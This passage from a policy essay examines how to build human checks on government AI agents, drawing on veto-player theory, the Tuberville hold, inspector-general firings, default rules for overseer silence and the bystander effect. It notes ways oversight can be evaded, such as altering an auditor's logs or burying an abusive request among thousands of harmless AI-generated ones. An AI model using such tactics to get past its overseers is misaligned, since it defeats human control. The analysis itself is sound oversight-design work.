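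The hardest problem, which also affects break-glass alerts, is that the executive would run the computers and so could alter the auditor or give it an incomplete log. Congress's experts could inspect the auditor before installation and later plant fake violations to see whether alerts arrived. If an agency was hiding one violation in five, ten fake violations would expose it about 89 percent of the time, provided its staff could not tell them from real ones.

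## Can checks be used to obstruct legitimate government?

An overseer who never leaks a secret can still do damage by refusing to approve a legitimate government action. He may dislike the policy or want an unrelated favour in return. Political scientists have studied such refusals mostly in legislatures, asking how many people must agree before anything changes.

### How extra vetoes narrow the choices

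Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. In American lawmaking, the House, the Senate and the president are veto players, though two thirds of each house can override the president.

Tax rates are a simple example, which Ganghof and Schulze also use in *Institutionen und Vetospieler*. Suppose the rate is 40 percent and one party wants 50. It prefers any rate closer to 50 than the present one, so it will accept anything between 40 and 60. In general, a player who wants x when the current rate is q accepts any rate between q and 2x − q. If several players must agree, the rate can change only to one that all of them accept.

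| Rates the players want | New rates that all of them accept |
|---|---|
| 50 | 40 to 60 |
| 50 and 44 | 40 to 48 |
| 50, 44 and 47 | 40 to 48 |
| 50, 44 and 42 | 40 to 44 |
| 50, 44 and 30 | none |

The player who wants 47 blocks nothing new, because a player whose preference lies between those of two others will accept every change that both of them accept. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls such a player "absorbed". The player who wants 30 blocks every change the others want, because he wants to cut the rate and they want to raise it. No rate between the lowest and highest preferences can change, because moving it either way makes some player worse off. With players at 44 and 50, that range is six points wide, and adding the player at 30 widens it to twenty.

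Tsebelis gives the example of the French president's power to refuse to sign the government's ordinances. This power makes no difference when the president and the parliamentary majority are on the same side. But François Mitterrand, a Socialist, refused to sign when he faced a right-wing majority, so the majority had to introduce the same measures as ordinary bills.

If a president picks five approvers for an AI agent because they share his views, the theory predicts that they will obstruct very little and, for the same reason, stop very little abuse. An approver from the opposing party would do more of both. Tsebelis declines to call the stability that vetoes create good or bad, because whether people welcome vetoes depends on whether they like the status quo.

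Ganghof and Schulze explain that the pure theory assumes players have complete information and act strictly on their policy preferences. Real approvers also misread files and refuse out of caution. If an action needs seven independent approvals and each approver says yes 90 percent of the time, all seven agree only 0.9^7, or 48 percent, of the time, even if nobody opposes the policy in principle. For the action to go through 90 percent of the time, each approver would have to say yes to 98.5 percent of requests. If any five of the seven approvals were enough, approvers who each say yes 90 percent of the time would let the action through 97 percent of the time. The 48 percent figure is too low if the approvers tend to object to the same requests, because their refusals then overlap.

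European governments made a change of this kind in 1987. Until then, an informal agreement let each government block decisions in their joint council. Tsebelis credits the switch to qualified majority voting with hundreds of new pieces of legislation and the completion of the single market within five years.

### Vetocracy and procedure

In *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (The American Interest, 2013), Francis Fukuyama argued that the United States has far too many veto points. He called the result a vetocracy, a system in which so many actors can block decisions that government can't adapt. One of his examples, borrowed from the legal scholar Robert Kagan, is the port of Oakland, which began planning in the 1970s to dredge its harbour for larger container ships. The Army Corps of Engineers, the Environmental Protection Agency, two wildlife and fisheries agencies and their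 state counterparts all had to approve. Opponents sued over successive plans for disposing of the toxic mud. The final plan came in 1994, at many times the original cost.

Fukuyama describes a cycle in which people distrust officials and demand more legal checks on them, the checks make government slower and more rigid, and the poor results deepen the distrust. He wants government to keep its goals but give agencies more freedom to pursue them, as governments in Europe and Japan do.

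In *The Procedure Fetish*, the law professor Nicholas Bagley (2019) makes a related case about the rules that agencies must follow before they act. He describes how Congress, the courts and the White House added requirements that were each reasonable alone but together frustrated action. His strongest evidence is that Republicans in Congress who wanted fewer regulations proposed more procedures: oral hearings with cross-examination, compulsory cost-benefit analysis and more review by judges. Democrats protested that this would paralyse agencies, but few of them asked whether the existing procedures were already doing so.

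The usual reply is that delay also prevents mistakes and abuse. Fukuyama counts the losses from the Oakland delay but not those it may have prevented, and someone did have to decide where to put the toxic mud. Procedure can also expose dishonesty. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the first Trump administration from adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the commerce secretary's official reason was contrived. The judges could compare his reason with the evidence only because the law required him to give one.

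Bagley agrees that procedures bring benefits. He calls choosing among them an optimisation problem and admits that we lack good evidence on how most of them affect the balance. He also warns against designing the law around fear of one bad presidency: "President Trump is temporary; administrative law is not." Fukuyama later acknowledged in The American Interest that American checks had restrained some of Trump's worst instincts, though he still thought vetocracy was harmful in the long run.

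Bagley's warning is persuasive for ordinary regulation, because a later government can usually repeal a bad rule. It is weaker for an AI agent that could jail opponents or command troops, because a government that abused the agent might be able to keep other parties from taking power. The warning remains persuasive for an agent that issues fishing permits.

### Senator Tuberville's hold

In February 2023 Tommy Tuberville, a Republican senator from Alabama, began blocking the promotion of generals and admirals to protest a Pentagon policy they had nothing to do with. The policy paid travel costs for service members who had to cross state lines for an abortion or other reproductive care. Tuberville said he would continue until the Pentagon dropped the policy or Congress wrote it into law.

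The Senate must approve thousands of military promotions and appointments a year. The Congressional Research Service's *S.Res. 444* (2023) explains that the Senate normally confirms them in large groups, which at that time required every senator's consent. On one day that September, it confirmed 4,280 military nominees this way. The congressional specialist Elizabeth Rybicki describes a hold as a senator's message to either party's leader that he would object.

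Tuberville had no formal veto, and the Senate could still vote on each officer separately. But he could make approval extremely slow. When 273 officers were waiting, separate votes would have taken about 689 hours, or 86 eight-hour days, during which the Senate could have done nothing else.

Tuberville had said in September that Senate leaders could bring up nominees one at a time. Several Republican colleagues tried this on 1 November, and he objected to individual officers again and again for three to four hours, according to the next day's Congressional Record (2023). The Congressional Record (2023) for 1 November shows that one of those colleagues, who said he had always defended Tuberville's holds, had suggested a compromise in which Tuberville would release the officers and put a hold on the under secretary of defense in charge of the policy.

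Democrats then tried to bypass him. On 14 November the Senate Rules Committee voted 9–7 along party lines for a temporary procedure, Stars and Stripes (2023) reported. It would have let a majority confirm officers in groups until the end of that Congress, but Democrats needed 60 votes to bring it to a final vote and held only 51 seats. Alabama's other senator, Katie Britt, opposed it, calling it an erosion of the Senate's constitutional role (Office of Senator Katie Britt, *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Statement on Rules Committee Action*, 2023).

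By early December the backlog exceeded 450, and some Republicans were open to the change. On 5 December Tuberville released everyone except the nominees for four-star rank, who numbered about 11. "We didn't get the win that we wanted," he said, according to NPR's *Sen. Tuberville drops his monthslong hold on military promotions* (2023). Bloomberg News' *Tuberville Ends Lengthy Blockade of Most US Military Promotions* (2023) reported that the Senate confirmed 425 officers within hours. Tuberville released the remaining nominees later that month. The 19th (2023) noted that the travel policy was the same as before the blockade. The second Trump administration ended the policy in January 2025.

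Tuberville defended his holds by saying that he was "fighting back against executive overreach" (Allen, 2023, *Pro-Life Senator Ends Holds on Most Military Promotions*), and a single senator has few other ways to make a department listen. But his complaint was about the policy, and he did not claim that the officers were unfit.

The tax-rate model does not cover this kind of obstruction. Tuberville's view on whether to promote these officers was close enough to everyone else's that, under the model, his veto should have made no difference. It mattered because other people badly wanted the promotions, so he could ask for something in return. An official whose signature an AI agent needed to defend a hospital network during an attack would have the same leverage, and could demand more for his consent the more urgent the action was.

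### Investigations as a partisan weapon

A committee without veto power can still keep an administration occupied with subpoenas and hearings. *Investigating the President* (2016), by Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler, counts days of congressional hearings into alleged executive misconduct from 1898 to 2014. The House investigated much more when the president's opponents controlled it, particularly in polarised periods. The link was weaker in the Senate. In earlier work on the years since 1953, Kriner and Schickler found that 20 extra days of hearings in a month lowered a president's approval by roughly 2.5 percentage points, which gives his opponents a motive to hold them.

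These findings fit two explanations equally well. The opposition may harass presidents, or a president's own party may ignore misconduct that deserves a hearing. David Mayhew, however, found little difference between divided and unified government when he looked only at the most publicised investigations between 1946 and 1990.

An inquiry can be useful even if its motive is partisan. In 2015 Kevin McCarthy, then the second-ranking House Republican, boasted on television that a committee on the deadly attack in Benghazi, Libya, had hurt Hillary Clinton's poll numbers. But the committee's requests for records helped reveal that she had used a private email server for government business.

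The two parties now accuse each other of "weaponization". In 2023 House Republicans set up a subcommittee on weaponization, claiming that the FBI and other agencies had targeted conservatives and pressed social media companies to suppress their speech. Democrats said the subcommittee was itself a weapon, meant to protect Trump from investigators. Since 2025 Democrats have applied the word to Justice Department cases against Trump's critics. In one of these cases, a grand jury indicted James Comey, a former FBI director, days after Trump publicly demanded prosecutions. A judge dismissed the indictment because the prosecutor's appointment was invalid.

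AI logs would give partisan investigators far more material. If an agent takes a million actions a year and gets 99.99 percent of them right, it still makes 100 mistakes. A hostile committee could hold a hearing on each one, and a friendly one could ignore them all. Requiring investigators to publish the error rate from a random sample along with their chosen examples would make both tactics harder.

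### The dismissal of the inspectors general

Presidents can also remove the officials who check them. Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside federal departments. On the night of 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email, citing "changing priorities". The law let him dismiss them, but he did not give Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each case that it required.

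Eight of the dismissed inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals had plainly broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again 30 days later, so she thought reinstatement would achieve too little to justify an order. The notice period was meant to give Congress time to object before an inspector left, but by the time of the ruling the inspectors had been gone for eight months.

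The administration's supporters could point out that Ronald Reagan dismissed all the inspectors general when he took office in 1981, although he rehired some. They could also argue that an inspector hostile to a new president might obstruct him with endless inquiries. The notice requirement addressed that worry, since a president with a real complaint could have put it in writing and dismissed the inspector a month later.

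The Pentagon's inspector general was among those Trump fired, but the office kept its staff, files and legal duties. Under an acting head, it later issued the report that faulted Defense Secretary Hegseth over the Signal chat. A body that checks government AI would be harder to disable if its career staff could keep testing systems and reporting to Congress without a confirmed head.

### A gridlocked Congress and government AI

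O'Keefe, who wants Congress to approve each AI system used in certain sensitive functions, concedes that gridlock already hampers Congress and that a polarised legislature might severely weaken the state's capacity to act. He mainly replies that the alternative is worse, because he finds it hard to imagine the executive automating itself without disaster unless Congress oversees it more aggressively. He adds that Congress has handled detailed decisions before. Early Congresses set the exact number of troops and even their daily rations, and Congress is still closely involved in buying major weapons.

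The main reply supports strong oversight but does not show that Congress must vote before each deployment. Reports, audits and spending limits are also forms of oversight, and none of them stops a useful system when Congress fails to act.

Weapons purchases are a better precedent than rations, but they win approval partly because Congress passes a defense policy bill every year and members attach other business to it. An AI approval could be attached to that bill too. As a separate bill, it would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so 41 senators could block it. One senator could not hold it up the way Tuberville held up the promotions, but the opposition party usually has at least 41 seats.

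Congress can fail to renew a law even when both houses want to. In March 2020, three surveillance powers expired. The House had just voted to renew them, and the Senate passed a slightly different version in May by 80–16. Trump then threatened a veto, the House called off its vote, and the powers were not renewed. Many people welcomed that outcome, but if an AI system's approval had expired in the same way, the government would have had to switch the system off even though large majorities wanted to keep it.

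O'Keefe's most convincing answer is the narrow scope of his plan. Besides criminal investigation, he suggests covering prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home, and he would leave out many agencies. Congress could also approve in advance the simpler "narrow" AI systems that are unlikely to replace civil servants on a destabilising scale. If Congress then deadlocked over a more powerful system, detectives and prosecutors would go on working as they do now, though the public would miss out on the savings that AI might have brought.

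That answer weakens as agencies come to depend on AI. Once a department has let most of its investigators go, an expired approval would halt its investigations, and legislators could demand almost anything in return for renewing it. Congress could reduce that danger by giving each approval a long wind-down period and requiring departments to keep enough trained staff to work without the system.

Congress could also write a guaranteed vote into the original law, so that each proposal reached the floor by a set date and needed only a simple majority. The Senate already treats most nominations this way, and O'Keefe compares his plan to confirming nominees. But a party that held the White House and both houses could then approve a dangerous system without any votes from the other party. The 60-vote rule makes obstruction easier, but it also forces the president to win over some opponents. O'Keefe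 does not say which he would choose. For systems that could arrest people or deploy troops, the higher threshold seems worth the greater risk of obstruction. A system that only sorts tips for detectives could be approved by a simple majority.

### Making obstruction harder

Deadlines stop an overseer from blocking a proposal by delaying a decision. Since the Reagan administration, major regulations have needed clearance from a White House office before they take effect. Bagley recalls that the office's reviews once dragged on interminably, until President Clinton limited each to 90 days. A deadline needs a rule for what happens when it passes, and it doesn't stop an overseer from promptly saying no. A senator's hold could expire after 30 days unless, say, nine colleagues joined it, a rule that would have required Tuberville to find allies by the end of March.

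Requiring written reasons would not have stopped him either, since he announced his reason publicly. The requirement helps more when the law also limits which reasons are allowed. A statute could let an approver refuse an AI action only because it was unlawful, outside the system's permitted uses, or based on missing or unreliable evidence. A refusal over abortion policy would then be void. A clever obstructor would cite a permitted ground instead, but he would have to explain it in writing, and a reviewer could compare his explanation with the file and his past decisions.

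His colleague's suggestion to move the hold to the official in charge followed a similar principle. It would have kept the pressure on the Pentagon while freeing people who could not change the policy. Likewise, an overseer who distrusts an agency's AI surveillance agent should be able to suspend it, but not the separate agent that pays the agency's pensions.

Override votes let a group overrule a single member who is blocking it, and the threat of one seems to have helped end the Tuberville hold. The Congressional Research Service's *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025) describes a September 2025 Senate change that made such votes easier by letting a simple majority confirm many executive nominees together. The change excludes the long lists of routine military promotions, so a senator could still hold those up. On an AI panel, an override should need more votes than the president's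 allies can supply. Otherwise they could override legitimate objections as well as obstruction.

Seating both parties on a panel can help if no single member's approval is essential. Suppose a panel has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and any three can approve an action. The president's allies can then ignore the other two. If the rule also requires at least one approval from each party, the president's allies need at least one opposition vote, and the opposition can block an action on its own only if both its members refuse.

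Two opposition members can still vote as a bloc. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, has six seats, allows no more than three members from one party and needs four votes for most important decisions. It often splits evenly and takes no action against the campaign in question. A deadlocked AI panel would likewise leave the agent idle, which is tolerable if the task is reading private messages but dangerous if a power grid needs to be restored. Since *Slaughter*, a president who can't persuade the opposition members may be able to fire them, so the statute should still require their approvals when their seats are empty.

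## What should happen when an overseer does not answer?

An overseer may fail to answer because they are asleep, overworked, undecided or hoping to avoid blame, or because nobody holds the post. A default rule determines how that silence is treated. Under the US Constitution, a bill becomes law if the president leaves it unsigned for ten days, not counting Sundays. But if Congress adjourns in that time and the president cannot return the bill, it dies, which is known as a pocket veto.

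A law on government AI could choose among four defaults:

- Silence refuses. Police who ask a judge for a warrant may not search until the judge signs.
- Silence approves. An American company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after filing its plans, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objects.
- Silence passes the request to someone else. In England, a developer whose council has not decided a planning application in time, usually eight weeks, can ask a national inspector to decide it.
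- Silence gives a short provisional approval. An AI agent might block suspicious payments for 48 hours while the overseer decides, and release them if he still has not answered.

Passing the request on only postpones the choice, because the last person in the chain may not answer either.

### Weighing benefits against harms

Suppose a share g of requests is legitimate. Each legitimate action is worth B, and each of the others does harm H. Approving an unanswered request gains B with probability g and loses H with probability 1 − g, while refusing it gains and loses nothing. On average, approval is better when:

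gB > (1 − g)H

In this example, the probability that an action is good (g) is 0.95, and the benefit of a good action (B) is 1. If a bad action does harm of 10, approving by default is better, because the expected benefit is 0.95 and the expected harm is 0.5. If the harm is 100, the expected harm is 5 and refusing by default is better. The two rules are equally good when a bad action does 19 times as much harm as a good one does good.

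A provisional approval can sometimes be better than both. Under the table's assumptions, it secures 80 percent of the benefit but allows only 10 percent of the harm, because staff can reverse most of what the agent did.

| Harm of a bad action | Silence refuses | Silence approves | Provisional approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0 | −4.05 | 0.26 |
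| 1,000 | 0 | −49.05 | −4.24 |

If the agent sends a secret file abroad, all the harm happens at once, so a provisional approval is as dangerous as a full one.

The value of g should also describe only the requests that get no answer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are bad. The overseers quickly approve 900 sound ones, refuse 10 bad ones and hesitate over the other 90. Of those 90, 40 are bad, so g is 0.56, compared with 0.95 for all requests, and approval is better only if a bad action does less than 1.25 times as much harm as a good one does good. If the overseers were silent because their network had failed, g would stay near 0.95.

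The formula also treats a refusal as final. If the agency can ask again the next morning, B should be only the value lost by waiting a day. If that loss is a tenth of the action's value, the break-even harm falls from 19 to 1.9.

### Arms sales, mergers and French permits

If Congress does not respond to a proposed foreign arms sale, that counts as approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) explains that the president must notify Congress 30 days before concluding a large sale, or 15 days before a sale to NATO members and a few other allies. The sale then goes ahead unless Congress passes a law against it. The notice period keeps running even when Congress is in recess.

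Objecting was easier under the 1974 rule, which gave the two houses a legislative veto. Since 1986 they have had to pass a joint resolution. The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2024) counts 298 resolutions of disapproval introduced between 1974 and December 2024. Congress has never blocked a sale with a joint resolution.

Congress came closest to blocking an arms sale in 1986, over missiles for Saudi Arabia. The Senate passed a resolution against the sale 73–22, and the House passed it 356–62. President Reagan vetoed the resolution but dropped the most controversial item, shoulder-fired Stinger missiles, from the sale. The Senate then voted 66–34 to override the veto, one vote short of the required two thirds.

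Legislators have more influence before the formal notice arrives. The State Department tells two committees about a planned sale 20 to 40 days earlier, and it generally holds back the formal notice if a member raises serious concerns. The Stimson Center's *Eroding what's left of congressional arms transfer oversight* describes this stage as useful because members can ask for changes in private, without a public dispute that might offend the buyer. But the hold is only a custom, so the department may ignore it. The administration can also skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency, as Secretary of State Marco Rubio did in March 2026 for sales to Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Kuwait.

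A rule that treats silence as approval restrains the executive far more when one person's objection can block an action than when objectors must pass a law over a veto.

American merger law makes objecting easier. Since 1976, companies planning a large merger have had to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days. If neither agency acts, the companies may complete the deal. Either agency can extend the wait by demanding more documents, but must go to court to stop the merger. In fiscal 2021, companies reported 3,520 deals and the agencies demanded more documents for 65, about 2 percent. The agencies can still sue after the wait ends, so their silence does not mean they have found the merger lawful.

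France adopted the broadest version. A law of November 2013 reversed the old rule that an office's silence meant refusal, and an unanswered request now normally counts as accepted after two months. The exceptions include most requests for money and cases in which automatic acceptance would endanger public security or basic liberties. When the rule took effect for the national government in 2014, it covered about 1,200 of some 3,600 procedures. Hugues Portelli and Jean-Pierre Sueur, two senators who reviewed the reform in 2015, criticised its complicated exceptions, which meant that citizens had to consult long lists to find out whether silence counted as acceptance or refusal.

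An earlier French ruling is closer to government AI. In 1995 the Constitutional Council struck out a provision in a bill that would have treated a request to install video surveillance as approved if the prefect, the state's local representative, did not answer within four months, reasoning that people's liberty should not depend on how promptly an official worked. The same reasoning would apply to an AI agent that watched the streets.

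Few studies isolate the effect of the default. The economist Thomas Wollmann studied a related change, a law that in 2001 exempted many smaller American mergers from notification. Investigations of the newly exempt deals almost stopped, and companies in that size range bought competitors more often. His result suggests that review can deter bad proposals even if reviewers let nearly everything through, as long as someone might read them. It does not show whether treating silence as refusal would have prevented more harm, or how many useful mergers that rule would have blocked.

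### Silence as a tactic

Where silence counts as approval, an overseer can stay silent to let an unpopular action go ahead without putting his name to it. If it turns out badly, he can say that he never voted for it. Congress deliberately used this effect to close military bases. Members found it hard to vote for closing a base in their own district, so from 1990 a commission drew up a list of closures that took effect unless Congress passed a law rejecting the whole list. Congress let all four lists drawn up between 1991 and 2005 take effect.

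That use was reasonable because the closures saved money and no member would have defended them alone. The same procedure would be a poor way to approve an AI agent that monitors protesters, since voters should be able to find out which officials agreed to it.

If silence counts as a refusal, an overseer can block an action without giving a reason that others could test. In March 2016, President Obama nominated Judge Merrick Garland to the Supreme Court. The Senate's Republican majority said the next president should fill the seat and held no hearing or vote. The nomination expired after 293 days. The senators did explain their position, but none of them had to argue that Garland was unfit. A rule voiding any refusal that lacks written reasons would not have applied, because they never issued a refusal.

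The default also determines what the written record contains. Overseers write mainly to object if silence counts as approval, and mainly to consent if it counts as refusal. When silence counts as refusal, every dangerous action that goes ahead has a signed approval. This is a reason to choose refusal as the default for actions that could do serious harm, even where the formula gives a close result.

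The best remedy for strategic silence is to pass an unanswered request to someone else, so that an overseer who keeps quiet loses his say. This fails if he can predict that the substitute will do what he wanted. Drawing the substitute at random from a list would make the decision harder to predict. Overseers could also be required to publish how many requests each left unanswered, which would help voters and journalists tell a busy official from an evasive one.

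### Boards that lost their quorum

A board without a quorum cannot answer even if its remaining members want to. Several American boards lost their quorums in 2025, and what happened next depended on each board's rules for working without one.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews the government's surveillance and counterterrorism work and has five seats. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed its Democratic members, leaving one member, Republican Beth Williams. According to The Record, the board could no longer open or close projects, though staff could continue those it had already approved. Two of the dismissed members sued, claiming that the "sole purpose and sole result" of the dismissals was to deny the board a quorum (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*).

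A trial judge ruled for them, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) gave little weight to the lost quorum when it considered whether they should return during the appeal. It noted that the Supreme Court had heard similar arguments about other boards and had still kept those boards' dismissed members out. The two were still fighting the case in November 2026, according to *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). Their lawyer argued that Congress had shown it wanted the board to be independent by moving the board out of the president's office.

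The board has nevertheless kept publishing. During an earlier vacancy, its staff could do little more than write background memos, according to POGO's *Key government privacy watchdog muzzled during surveillance debate*. In October 2024, while it still had a quorum, the board adopted rules that let staff issue reports without one. The PCLOB policy also lets a single remaining member hire staff.

In April 2026 the staff published a report supporting Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Williams had also urged Congress to renew it. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes Senator Ron Wyden's complaint that Trump had illegally fired members and that the only one left was a former Trump appointee. The staff have also criticised the executive. PCLOB's *Events and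 Press* lists a report that found the FBI's method for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour. Rules for an empty board can keep expert work going, but they give whoever remains a lot of influence over it.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which needs four votes for most important decisions, had no such arrangement for its main work. According to CBS News' *the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026), a Republican commissioner resigned in January 2025, Trump removed the Democratic chairwoman weeks later, and another Republican resigned by the end of April. That left the commission one member short of a quorum, which it would have kept if Trump had not removed the chairwoman. A third Republican left in October, and only two Democrats remain.

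Staff still publish campaign finance reports and accept complaints, but the commission cannot open investigations, impose fines or give formal advice. It closed 180 cases in the year before it lost its quorum and has closed none by a vote since. The backlog grew from 154 cases to 307 in a year. In July 2026, two members of Congress, one from each party, asked the commission to help stop AI chatbots from giving voters false information, and a commissioner replied that the commission "cannot proceed".

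When the FEC does not act on a complaint, the accused benefit. Complaints about a group that supports Trump and about Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat, are both stalled, the latter filed by a conservative group. Each of the accused has either denied the accusations or not answered them. Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, reports that nearly a third of the cases are approaching the five-year limit for enforcement, after which the accused no longer face penalties.

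In early December 2026 a Senate committee sent two Republican nominees for the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to the full Senate. If both are confirmed, the FEC will have four members, two from each party, so any one of them could block a case. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* that former Republican commissioners had urged the Senate to hurry, warning that Democrats, who take control of it in January, could hold up the nominees "indefinitely".

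Some vacancies have been temporary. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions, lacked a quorum from January 2025 until January 2026. During that time, regional offices continued some investigations and ran workplace elections, but the board could not issue final decisions, as National Law Review's *NLRB Has a Quorum* (2026) explains. The Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting machines, lost all its remaining members in July 2026, when Trump dismissed its two Democrats and the last Republican resigned. A White House official cited *Slaughter* as authority for the dismissals, according to NHPR's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission* (2026).

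### Who gains from an empty board

Suppose the law requires a board's consent before an agency may use a surveillance agent. If silence counts as consent, a president who wants to use the agent can dismiss the board's members and wait for the deadline to pass. If silence counts as refusal, he needs a working board to get consent.

Treating silence as refusal instead gives the president's opponents a way to block the system. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Senate can deprive a commission of its quorum by not confirming nominees. Senators who disliked the surveillance agent could keep it off for years without voting against it.

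The president's incentive changes if he would rather not have the agent. Congress might require an AI agent to search his departments' payments for fraud, but also require a board's consent for each new inquiry. If the board's silence counts as refusal, he can stop new inquiries by leaving the board without members. In this case silence should count as approval, at least for reading the government's own accounts.

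A statute should therefore treat a working board that misses a deadline differently from a board that cannot meet. For a working board, the formula is a sensible guide. For a board that cannot meet, the safer default is usually the outcome opposed by whoever can keep its seats vacant. When both the president and the Senate can do that, no single default works against both. A limited compromise would bar new systems but let those already in use continue for a fixed period, such as 60 days. Requests to search private records could go to a judge, whom neither side can remove by leaving a seat empty, because sending them to an official the president appoints would reward him for the vacancy.

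### Deadlines, incomplete requests and floods

The same practical details affect each default differently.

| Default | If the deadline is short | If the request is incomplete | If requests arrive in a flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence refuses | Sound requests that need study fail | The requester loses, so he has a reason to complete it | His sound requests get stuck behind the rest |
| Silence approves | More requests pass unread | He may gain by leaving out a problem | Bad requests pass unread |
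| Silence passes the request on | The substitute gets most of the work | The substitute inherits the gaps | The substitute is soon overwhelmed as well |
| Provisional approval | The overseer may still be reading when it starts | The agent acts on a partial account for a while | Many short permissions can add up to a lasting one |

If answers take two days on average and follow the exponential pattern used earlier for approvers in a crisis, 37 percent of requests will still be unanswered after two days but only 5 percent after six. A longer deadline therefore makes the choice of default matter much less, but requests that nobody answers wait longer.

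A deadline can also make overseers careless. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before its review deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data, but a 2012 study by Carpenter's team found a similar pattern. The FDA did not automatically approve a drug when its deadline passed. If it had, reviewers who ran out of time would have released the drug by doing nothing.

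The law must also define when the response period begins. Under the French rule, the period for automatic acceptance begins only once the office has every document it requires. American merger reviewers can likewise pause the waiting period by demanding more documents, which the companies may need months to produce. If overseers had no such power, an agency could submit a vague description of an AI agent and wait for automatic approval, but an overseer with unlimited power to request more information could delay a decision indefinitely. A reasonable compromise would allow the overseer one request for missing material early in the period, and void any automatic approval based on a false or incomplete account.

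The approval should also lapse if the system changes. Arms-sale law has a useful precedent. If the government upgrades a weapon's sensitive technology after notifying Congress of a sale, it must report and justify the upgrade to Congress at least 45 days before delivery. A large enough upgrade counts as a new sale. An AI agent can change more between request and use than a missile does, because its developer may replace the underlying model in an afternoon.

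AI-generated requests put the most strain on a rule that treats silence as approval. Suppose an agency's AI agents send 1,000 requests a day, of which 5 percent are bad, and overseers can read only 100, chosen at random. Under this rule, about 45 bad actions a day go ahead unread. Treating silence as refusal would block those 45 but also about 855 legitimate ones.

The two defaults also give the agency opposite incentives. If silence counts as approval, an official who wants to hide one abusive request faces a 10 percent chance that somebody reads it. If he has the agents send another 9,000 harmless requests, the chance falls to 1 percent. If silence counts as refusal, those extra requests make it less likely that anyone will approve the one he cares about, so he has a reason to send fewer. Extra requests would still take up the overseers' time at the expense of other agencies that share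 them, so each agency would need its own share of that time.

Capping the number of automatic approvals can preserve some of their speed. Each agency might choose up to ten unanswered requests a day to count as approved, provided staff can reverse the actions, and the rest would count as refused. The law should also judge requests by their combined effect. Otherwise, an agent that needs consent to copy a million tax files could make a million requests to copy one file each. The law should specify whether an automatic reply counts as an answer, because an overseer could meet the deadline by having an AI model approve or refuse everything within a second, without anyone looking at the requests.

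## Who is responsible when several officials sign?

An overseer can meet every deadline by signing requests he has not read, and he may feel safer doing so when colleagues will sign too. Suppose a government's AI agent asks permission to freeze a company's bank accounts. Three officials approve, the company misses its payroll, and it emerges that the agent had confused it with a firm of a similar name. Joint approval could have failed in three ways:

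- each official read the file less carefully because two others would also read it;
- investigators cannot establish whose mistake let the request through;
- the department punishes the junior official who signed last, although she never had access to the evidence.

Hamilton claimed that sharing executive power among several people hides faults, by which he meant that it makes them harder for investigators to trace. This does not show that people who share a duty become careless, or that the wrong person gets blamed.

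### Why people do less when others could act

The best-known evidence on carelessness comes from emergencies. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, seated students alone in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later began to choke and beg for help. The student could not tell whether anyone else was helping. The experimenters timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

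The table's last column uses their formula for groups, 1 − (1 − P)^n, where P is the chance that one person reports the seizure in time and n is the number of people who hear about it.

| People who seemed to hear the seizure | Each one's chance of reporting it before it ended | Average time | Chance that at least one would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
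| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

Each student became much less likely to act as the group grew, but the victim's chance of getting help before the seizure ended hardly changed. Help would have come later in larger groups. A lone bystander would have acted within 45 seconds about half the time, while nobody in a group of five would have acted by then. The students who stayed in their rooms were still concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right.

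Those percentages come from groups of only 13 or 26 students, but later work confirms the general pattern. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results from over 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies and when the bystanders were not strangers. In an earlier experiment by Fischer's group, described in *The Psychologist*, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small, 50 percent of participants went to help if they were alone and 6 percent if someone else was present. When he was large, the figures were 44 and 40 percent.

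Philpot, Liebst and colleagues found more hopeful evidence in *Would I be Helped?* (2019), which studied 219 security camera clips of public quarrels and fights in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander tried to calm things down in 90.9 percent of the clips, and each additional bystander raised the odds of this by about 10 percent. On average, though, only about four of the sixteen people present stepped in.

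Approvers have less excuse than bystanders to assume that the job belongs to somebody else, because someone has assigned it to them. But an official who approves requests on a screen is in some ways more like the student with the intercom than like a passer-by, because he can't see whether his colleagues are reading the file. A wrong company name is also much easier to miss than a fight in the street.

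### When two checkers are worse than one

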